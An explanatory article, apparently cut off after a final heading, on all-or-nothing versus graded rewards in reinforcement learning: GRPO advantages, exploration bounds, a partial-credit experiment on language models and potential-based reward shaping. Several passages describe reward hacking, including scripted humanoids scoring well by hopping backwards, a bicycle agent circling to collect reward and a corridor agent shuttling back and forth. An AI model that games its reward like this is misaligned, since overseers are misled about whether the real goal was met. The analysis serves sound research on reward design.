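# All-or-nothing and graded rewards in reinforcement learning, and how each relates to the real goal

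## What is the difference between an all-or-nothing reward and a graded one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the correct action. It receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use the method on robots and game-playing programs, and since 2022 AI companies have used it at scale on large language models. The designers must decide early whether the agent earns anything for a partly completed task. An *all-or-nothing* reward (many papers say *binary*) has one value for full success and another for everything else. A *graded* reward also has values in between, which give partial credit.

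### A robot and a cup

A robot arm might have to carry a cup to a table. At each time step, the robot reads its situation, called the *state*, which might be the angles and speeds of its joints. It then takes an *action*, such as applying a voltage to each motor, and receives a reward, which is always a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a pick-and-place robot in these terms, with a reward of +1 for each object it places.

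The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Formally, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every state, and training changes those probabilities. One complete attempt, from the starting position until the robot delivers the cup or runs out of time, is a *rollout* (older texts say "episode"). The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the attempt, usually with later rewards counted for less:

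$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here γ, the *discount*, is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot gets 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.99. Delivery at step 20 gives a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, and delivery at step 60 gives about 0.55, so a faster policy scores better. With γ = 1, both deliveries return 1, and speed no longer matters. An exercise in Sutton and Barto describes a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping. This is partly because a robot that wanders for an hour before escaping earns as much as one that heads straight for the exit.

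The designer wants the robot to put the cup on the table with the coffee still in it, without elbowing anyone on the way. That is the *goal*, whether or not anyone has written down a way to measure it. To judge the finished robot, the designer needs a measure, such as the share of 100 trial runs that end with the cup upright on the table within a minute. That is the *task metric*. The reward is the number that the training program computes and feeds to the agent. The three can be similar, but they don't have to be. This task metric doesn't measure whether the robot elbows anyone, and the designer may well train on a reward that differs from the task metric, for instance by adding a bonus for moving towards the table.

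### When the reward arrives, and how many values it has

Two separate questions about a reward often get run together. One is when it arrives, at the end of the attempt or at every step. The other is how many values it can take. Four simple rewards fill the four combinations:

| | Two values | Many values |
|---|---|---|
| **Only at the end** | 1 on delivery, 0 otherwise | The fraction of tests that a finished program passes |
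| **At every step** | −1 per step until delivery, then 0 | Minus the distance from cup to table |

In coding, a graded reward can be the fraction of tests a program passes, called a *pass-rate reward*. An agent whose program passes seven out of ten tests receives a reward of 0.7. The agent still receives this reward only once, after it has finished the program and the test suite has run.

Partial credit, in the sense that matters for learning, means that some failures score better than others. A reward of −1 per step, which Sutton and Barto mention as a common choice for mazes, is hard to classify because it arrives constantly but gives no partial credit. Until the first delivery, the robot gets −1 at every step whatever it does. The return equals minus the number of steps, so it takes many values, but they only rank the successes. If the designer cuts every attempt off at 200 steps, every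 failure returns −200, whether the cup stopped an inch from the table or never left the shelf. A discounted reward of 1 on delivery also ranks successes by speed and gives every failure 0.

When describing timing, it is most useful to call a reward *sparse* if it is informative at few time steps, often only the last, and *dense* if it is informative at many. By that standard, a reward of −1 per step is sparse. The literature uses the words more loosely. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor marks the end of each robot attempt as a success or a failure, for a reward of 1 or 0. The paper accurately calls this a "sparse binary reward", since it is informative only at the end and has two possible values. But in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a paper on coding, "sparse" means full reward for passing every test and "dense" means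 credit in proportion to the tests passed, although both rewards arrive at the same time. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the words to make the same distinction.

Other papers classify rewards by timing alone. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) calls a reward "delayed" if it comes only at the end, and "sparse" if it falls between delayed and immediate. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) calls a reward sparse if the share of possible state transitions that earn more than the usual base reward is above zero but far below one. By this definition, a reward of −1 per step is also sparse, since only the final step earns more than the base of −1. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry and make espresso. They describe their feedback as sparse and based on the outcome of each trial, while the model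 they fit to it predicts how many steps remain until success. Readers therefore have to check which property a paper means by "sparse".

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, draw a related line more carefully. Their *temporal* sparsity is about timing: the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. Their *spatial* sparsity means that few actions score high. Either can occur without the other, and they note that earlier theory usually does not distinguish them. Spatial sparsity is not quite the same as having two values, and their own model shows why. An agent chases a target, and the main part of its reward is proportional to

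$$e^{-\kappa d^2/2}$$

where *d* is the distance by which it finally misses. On paper this is a graded reward, since it takes every value between zero and its maximum. With a small κ the curve is a broad hump, and an agent far from the target can still tell better from worse. With a large κ it is a spike. At κ = 100, a miss of 0.1 earns about 61% of the maximum and a miss of 0.5 earns less than a hundred-thousandth of it. An agent that starts half a unit away might as well be facing an all-or-nothing reward. Many values are no help unless they differ in the region where the agent's attempts actually land.

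### What the reward should express

Sutton and Barto's classic rule for choosing a reward is that it should tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. They say knowledge about how to win belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

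This advice allows some graded rewards. The same section of the chapter describes, without objection, a walking robot that earns reward at every step in proportion to its forward motion. The designer wants forward motion, and more of it is better. A reward for moving a cup closer to the table, however, rewards a means rather than the goal, because a cup hovering an inch above the table is worth no more to the person waiting for coffee than a cup on the shelf. The pass-rate reward is harder to classify. Each test checks something the customer asked for, but a program that meets seven requirements out of ten may be useless.

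The rule is also less absolute than it sounds. In their closing chapter Sutton and Barto concede that with a sparse reward the agent may wander aimlessly for long periods. Their preferred remedy leaves the reward alone and gives the agent a rough initial estimate of how much return to expect from each state. They repeat the warning that well-meant extra rewards for subgoals can produce an agent that never reaches the overall goal. But they also report experiments in which an agent with limited time or computing power got closer to the designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one. Evolution, they point out, did something similar: animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes.​

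So the rule is a strong default, which a designer can have good reason to break.

### How a verifier's marks train a language model

A language model fits the same scheme. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is one complete answer. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the reward is typically zero until the answer ends, and nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The return then equals the final score, however long the answer is.

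For mathematics and code, that score can come from a *verifier*, a program that checks the result using, for example, an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules could compare it with the correct answer. DeepSeek added a second reward, with the same weight, for putting the reasoning between the required tags, so even this well-known example of right-or-wrong training gave some partial credit for format.

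A single score says little about which way to change the model. A reward of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. A common solution, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is to have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts with one another. The *advantage* of rollout *i* in a group of *G* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

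$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer gets that same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned model. The arithmetic is the same with a verifier, and a group of four answers is enough to show it.

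Say a model writes four programs for one coding task, and they pass 10, 8, 2 and 0 of its ten tests. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation, which Bay and Yearick (2026) put at the centre of their analysis in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, is √(k(G−k))/G for *k* correct answers out of *G*. Here that is √3/4, or about 0.433. The working program gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Under the pass-rate reward, the scores are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.412.

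| Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| 8 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.73 |
| 2 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.21 |

(Some variants of the method skip the division. The all-or-nothing advantages are then 0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs.)

The program in the second row passes eight of the ten tests but does not work. The all-or-nothing reward gives it the same reward as the program that passes none, and training pushes the model away from both. With the pass-rate reward, training instead pushes the model towards writing more programs like it. This is desirable if the program is two small repairs from correct, but undesirable if it passes the eight tests by a shortcut that could never pass the other two.

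If the best program had failed a single test, the pass-rate column would barely change, but the all-or-nothing scores would all be 0. With no spread between those scores, the model would learn nothing from the task.

### The trade-off

Task metrics are often sparse, as Booth and colleagues noted in 2023, so designers instead train on a *proxy reward*, which tracks the task metric imperfectly. This risks *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the goal. For example, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh wrote scripts that made a simulated humanoid robot hop along facing backwards or rock in place. On walking and crawling tasks, these scripts collected about as much reward as the high-scoring trained policies.

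The same researchers describe a choice between two extremes. Proxy rewards and added hints can be easy to learn from but poorly aligned with what the designer intends, while a reward given only when the robot completes the task can be well aligned but too sparse to learn from efficiently. Yang and colleagues see a similar tension in language models, where each component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, but a model rewarded only for its final answer can reach the right one through faulty reasoning. How serious the drawbacks of each extreme are depends on how often the untrained agent succeeds by luck and how much a half-finished task is worth.

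## Why is it hard to learn from an all-or-nothing reward?

An agent that earns nothing until it fully succeeds has to succeed once by luck before training can improve it. On a task with many steps, this can take a very long time. Even after the first success, a pass-or-fail reward gives little information about which parts of an attempt were good.

### Waiting for the first success

Imagine a lock with 20 switches and a bulb that lights only when all 20 are in the right position. An agent that sets the switches at random gets each one right with probability one half, so an attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. For *n* switches this is

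$$\frac{1}{p} = 2^n$$

and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each extra switch doubles the wait.

If the same lock had a display showing how many switches are right instead of a bulb, the agent could work on each switch separately. It could start from any setting and flip one switch at a time, keeping the flip if the number rises and reversing it if the number falls. After 21 attempts, it would know the correct position of every switch.

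Most agents do better than a coin flip at each step, but if one mistake ruins the task, their chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 0.6% of attempts. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 37%.

The lock is also unusually well suited to partial credit, because every correct switch is real progress. Programs are less suited to it, because changing one character can completely alter what a program does. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, considered it difficult to judge whether an incorrect program is useful at all, and described the search for a correct one as having "a very sparse reward signal".

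### When a penalty for every step is enough

Much of the wait for a reward comes from repeating actions the agent has already tried. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) analysed how long an agent using Q-learning takes to find a goal in an unfamiliar world. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return it can expect from each action in each state. In the version they analysed, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

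Suppose the agent earns 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and every estimate starts at 0. Until the agent reaches the goal, each update replaces a 0 with another 0. As Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, the agent doesn't even have a record of which actions it has tried. It therefore wanders at random, and the time to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, imagine a corridor of 20 doors, each with one handle that opens it and another that sends the agent back to the start. An agent that picks handles at random needs about 2.1 million pulls on average to get through.

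The exponential wait disappears if the agent receives −1 for every action. Each try lowers an action's estimate, so untried actions look better and the agent explores systematically. Koenig and Simmons proved that, with this reward, the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) gives the bound as the number of available actions times the square of the number of states. For the corridor, this is roughly 800 steps, ignoring a constant factor. Koenig and Simmons also showed, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, that no method that starts without knowledge of its world has a worst case that grows more slowly.

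The step penalty removes the exponential wait without giving any partial credit. The designer can also keep the original reward of 1 at the goal and start every estimate at 1 instead of 0. With discounting, trying an action that doesn't reach the goal then lowers its estimate, and the same cubic bound holds. The difficulty in the corridor therefore comes from combining an all-or-nothing reward with pessimistic starting estimates. Occasional random actions don't remove it. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) describes a task in which an agent that explores this way needs exponentially many attempts under a goal-only reward, but far fewer after reward shaping. It attributes the difference to whether the starting estimates are optimistic for the reward in use.

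Sowerby and colleagues compared the two rewards on a line of 60 states, and the agent learned faster with the step penalty. A random walker would cross that line in about 3,500 moves, so the test doesn't show the exponential wait. They also found that partial credit can slow learning. The agent learned more slowly with a slightly smaller penalty at 19 evenly spaced subgoals than with no subgoals.

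These proofs cover worlds where an action always has the same effect. Koenig warns that when outcomes are random, a few unlucky results can make a good action look bad, and an agent that always takes the best-looking action may never try it again. The remedy also depends on the agent returning to states it recognises. A language model's state is all the text so far, which almost never repeats exactly, and GRPO, the training method described earlier, keeps no table of estimates. Under GRPO, a penalty of −1 per token would give longer failed answers lower scores, so the model could improve its score by giving up early.

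### Groups with nothing to compare

Under GRPO, a group of rollouts with equal rewards teaches the model nothing. If each of *N* rollouts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1−*p*)^*N* and all succeed with probability *p*^*N*. The chance of an uninformative group is therefore

$$(1-p)^N + p^N$$

With *p* = 0.5% and *N* = 16, this is about 92%.

| Chance of success per rollout | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
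|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.5% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 72.6% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct rollout, but each takes more compute. At a success rate of 0.5%, the model still produces about 200 rollouts for every correct one. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), which gives the same formula, notes that careful task selection can only shift effort to tasks that give a signal. It cannot create a signal where *p* is exactly zero.

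*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems where almost no sampled attempts succeed. On a hard set of mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% at *pass@16*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The training signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed, so training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore describes GRPO as a natural curriculum, though one that neglects problems beyond that edge.

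When a rare success occurs, GRPO gives it a very large weight. One correct rollout among 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each failure has −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general rule that a correct rollout's weight is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If the one correct answer was a lucky guess, GRPO strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The variant in *Max Out GRPO Signal* skips the division by the standard deviation, partly to avoid such extreme weights.

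A common response is to discard the uninformative groups and sample more tasks. This steadies training, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model must generate full rollouts before any group can be discarded. Its method estimates each task's difficulty first and keeps those of medium difficulty. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, models performed worse when more problems had no correct rollout, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that groups with no correct rollout cause the poor performance, because a weaker model will fail more problems completely anyway.

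### One bit per attempt

A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. It carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. In general, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.5%, each attempt provides about 0.045 bits of information, so 22 attempts provide about as much as one verdict that is equally likely to be success or failure. For the lock with 20 switches, each attempt provides about 0.00002 bits. Picking out one of the 2²⁰ settings takes 20 bits, which at that rate requires about a million attempts, roughly the same as the waiting time.

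A graded reward can carry more information than an all-or-nothing one. For example, the fraction of ten tests passed can take 11 values, so it can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. In practice it carries less, because some scores are much more common than others.

An all-or-nothing reward gives at most one bit of feedback per attempt, whether a model writes a one-word answer or an agent works for eight hours and writes 100,000 tokens. Longer tasks take more time and computation per attempt without giving more feedback, and if every step can go wrong, the success rate also falls.

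An all-or-nothing reward shows only whether an attempt succeeded, but a failed attempt can provide other information to learn from. It may leave error messages or, if the task was to move a cup, a record of where the cup ended up. Some methods also relabel a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve.

### Praise and blame for every step

Suppose a model tries a problem, spends 300 tokens on a dead end, backs out and reaches the right answer. In another attempt, it gets nine steps right but makes an arithmetic mistake in the tenth and gets the answer wrong. If each attempt receives a single reward, training makes the dead end more likely and the nine good steps less likely. Working out which actions contributed to a result is called *credit assignment*.

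GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it has no separate way to identify which steps helped. Training on many rollouts can still pick out the useful steps, because they appear more often in successful rollouts, but this is slow. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem include a certain check, and answers succeed 60% of the time with the check and 50% without it. The overall success rate is 55%, so answers with the check score 0.05 above average. But each individual score is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaged over 100 answers that include the check, the random error is still about 0.05, as large as the effect. Halving that error takes about 400 such answers. A long answer contains many such choices, and the same few rewards are used to evaluate all of them.

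### Whether training adds anything new

Training that can only reinforce correct answers the model already produces may never teach it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens with current methods. They compared models' pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, before and after training with a verifier on mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

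The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, one original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models better at finding some answers they could already find, but left them unable to find others.

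A made-up example shows how both changes can happen at once. A model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen from about 96% to 50%. With eight rollouts per problem, the number Yue and colleagues used in their training runs, 92% of the groups of rollouts for B would contain no correct answer at the start of training. Most of the updates would therefore come from A, and the model could lose its slight ability on B.

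A model given enough attempts might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. They saw the same pattern in code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) cites a different team's statistically significant gains in pass@*k*, including a lasting gap on a newer version of a coding benchmark that Yue and colleagues used. That team suspected that the original model was guessing.

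The claim is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much more training would change the result. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original model still did better than the trained one at large *k*. They suggest that better exploration or tasks with several rounds of interaction might help. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did expand the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that problems with no correct rollout give standard training nothing to reinforce, but argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can overcome this.

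Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a more exact way to express how far a model's reach extends. They compare the model π̂ with a reference π that gives good answers. The *coverage profile* is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* an answer drawn from the reference. In words, it is the share of the reference's answers that the model is at least *N* times less likely to give. If the reference gives an answer with probability 10% and the model with probability 0.01%, the ratio is 1,000. That answer counts as missing at *N* = 100 but not at *N* = 10,000. A low value means good coverage.

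Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-*N*, which draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The amount by which it falls short of the reference is proportional to the coverage profile, up to constant factors. They also prove that predicting the next token, the way language models first learn from text, tends to produce good coverage. They call this the *coverage principle*. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". This fits the arithmetic of uninformative groups, since a group of *N* rollouts will usually contain no correct answer when correct answers are much rarer than one in *N*.

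### An experiment with partial credit

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested how much a model's starting ability matters, and whether partial credit can make up for a lack of it, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026). They took several small language models and trained two copies of each. The *primed* copy learned to give the target answer more often, and the *suppressed* copy learned to almost never give it.

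In one task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation that compares life to a box of chocolates. Under the all-or-nothing reward, any failure earned 0. A success earned between 0.5 and 1, with less for extra text around the quotation. The graded reward was

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where *D* is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation, and *n* is the length of the longer text. The unmodified models produced the quotation at these rates:

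| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Partial credit helped most when success was rare but not absent. It didn't help Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training. All the suppressed models also stayed at 0% under both rewards.

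The all-or-nothing reward brought the primed copy of Qwen3-1.7B to 98.7% exact matches, and the graded reward did worse. Clay and colleagues think the graded reward gave too little incentive to get the quotation exactly right. The quotation has 68 characters, so one wrong letter still earns about 0.985 and leaving off the last word earns about 0.94, compared with 1 for an exact match.

The other task, from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was to count the pairs of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (4*x* − 3*y*)(3*x* + 2*y*). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

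The all-or-nothing reward paid 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For the graded reward, a larger language model looked for five milestones in the finished solution, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the double-counted pair. They were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, or 0.6 in total. The values rose so that the model would not settle for the early steps. The answer 117 earned 1 and the near miss 118 earned 0.6, and there were penalties for going round in circles and for leaving out the final answer box. Clay and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then sampled 128 answers from each:

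| | Primed | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The unmodified model gave 5 correct answers out of 128 before training, 13 after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 118 after training with partial credit. The gap between 13 and 118 is far too large to be sampling noise, while the two results for the primed model differ by a single answer. The graded reward had the advantage of ranking failures, but it did not solve credit assignment within a rollout, because it also arrived as one score at the end.

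Under partial credit, the suppressed model's average reward climbed to about 0.6. This would have looked like steady progress to someone watching only the reward, but the model never gave the right answer. Clay and colleagues see the rise as relearning through intermediate steps, although 0.6 is also exactly the reward for the near miss 118.

Clay and colleagues argue, against Yue and colleagues, that the limit comes from the all-or-nothing reward and not from reinforcement learning itself, but their results only partly support this. A model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 128, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the unmodified model could already solve the AIME problem. Partial credit made a rare success common, which is very useful but is still sharpening. Models that start with a success rate of zero are a better test, and their rate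 stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues do report that some of the trained model's solutions combined partial steps in new ways, which may support their argument.

A low starting rate also doesn't fully explain why the all-or-nothing reward did so badly on the AIME problem. Qwen2-7B started slightly lower on the quotation, at 3.5%, but reached 99.9% after a plateau of about 40 training steps.

The experiment covers one quotation and one mathematics problem. The success rates are for the problem the model trained on, so they don't show that it got better at mathematics in general. The partial credit was also unusually good because Clay and colleagues already knew the solution when they chose the five milestones and decided how to score 118. For an unsolved problem, a designer would have to guess which steps lead to the answer.

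## When does partial credit leave the goal unchanged?

Adding partial credit to a reward can change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of partial credit never does. The agent gains credit when it moves to a better position, loses it when it moves back, and keeps none for partial progress when the attempt ends. This kind of credit doesn't necessarily speed up learning, and it has no effect in the usual way of training language models.

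### The bicycle and the corridor

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides on the theorem, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

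A short corridor shows the same problem in numbers. The goal is four steps away, and arriving pays 1 and ends the attempt. To speed up learning, the designer adds 0.1 for every step forward, while a step back costs nothing. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal returns

$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3) + 0.99^3 \approx 1.36$$

An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects 0.1 on every second step:

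$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

Even one step from the goal, the agent gets a higher return by turning back. Entering the goal gives a return of 1.1, while stepping away and then moving back and forth forever gives about 4.97.

A time limit doesn't solve this. If the designer stops every attempt after 20 steps, the highest possible return is about 1.92. To get it, the agent walks to the last square before the goal, steps back and forth eight times, and enters the goal on step 20. Because it still reaches the goal on every attempt, it would get a perfect score on a metric that counts only arrivals.

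The obvious fix is to subtract 0.1 for each step back. Shuttling then returns only 0.05, and going straight to the goal is clearly best. The 0.05 remains because each penalty comes one step after the credit it cancels, so discounting makes the penalty slightly smaller. The theorem's version of the fix also removes this remainder.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues start from a *potential*, written Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The designer usually chooses higher numbers for states that seem closer to success. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the designer adds this to the original reward:

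$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem says that, under standard conditions, a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

To prove this, add up the extra rewards over an attempt that visits states *s*₀, *s*₁, and so on up to *s*_T, discounting each as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

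The move into *s*₁ adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the move out of it subtracts the same amount, so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state except the last, which makes this a telescoping sum.

Two terms remain, γ^TΦ(*s*_T) and −Φ(*s*₀). If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the designer can make the first term zero by setting the potential of the final state to zero. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

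The argument also works when actions have random outcomes, because the terms cancel in every attempt and therefore in the average. It also shows, as Klassen points out, that a policy that was nearly optimal under the original reward is still nearly optimal, with exactly the same shortfall.

In the corridor, let the potential be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the four squares before the goal, and 0 at the goal. The first three steps forward now give rewards of 0.099, 0.098 and 0.097. The last step gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal but loses 0.3 as the potential falls to 0. Stepping back from the second square to the first gives a reward of −0.1.

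| Reward | Straight to the goal | Shuttling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, nothing else | 0.97 | 0 |
| Plus 0.1 per step forward | 1.36 | 5.03 |
| Plus 0.1 forward and −0.1 back | 1.36 | 0.05 |
| Plus γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | 0.97 | 0 |

The first and last rows match because the starting square has a potential of 0. The agent still gets useful feedback, since its first step forward earns a reward immediately. But an agent that is on the square before the goal when time runs out also loses its 0.3, so its return is 0, the same as if it had never moved. This form of partial credit rewards progress as it happens but gives every failed attempt the same total.

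### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a potential difference is the only change of this kind that preserves the best policy in every environment. Any other addition might be harmless in a particular task, but it changes the best policy in at least one environment.

If an added reward doesn't come from a potential, at least two routes from the same state collect different totals of it. In some tasks, the route that collects more is slightly worse under the original reward, so the added reward can lead the agent to choose the worse route.

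The original proof of the converse assumed that the designer knows nothing about the environment, not even whether the agent can jump from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that the converse also holds with some partial knowledge. For example, a designer may know that a robot moves only between neighbouring squares of a grid, but not where the walls are. A potential difference is still the only addition that is safe in every such grid, provided the agent might be able to control which neighbouring square it reaches.

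With more knowledge of the environment, a designer can sometimes use other additions safely, such as the flat penalty of 0.1 for stepping back in the corridor. The converse is only that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading it as a claim that all useful shaping must come from a potential.

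A bonus that the agent can collect only once can still change which route it learns, even though going in circles can't multiply the bonus. Suppose a second route to the goal takes eight steps instead of four and passes a checkpoint on its fourth step. Without a bonus, the short route returns 0.97 and the long one 0.93. A one-time bonus of 0.1 at the checkpoint raises the long route's return to 1.03, so the agent learns to take the long route.

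*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that language models write for other agents. These rewards include components, such as penalties for stagnation, that need not take the form the theorem requires, so the paper claims no guarantee that they leave the goal unchanged. It adds that bonuses given at every step are riskier than one-time bonuses, because they can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. Human experts also write rewards that favour the wrong behaviour.

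### The potential at the end of an attempt

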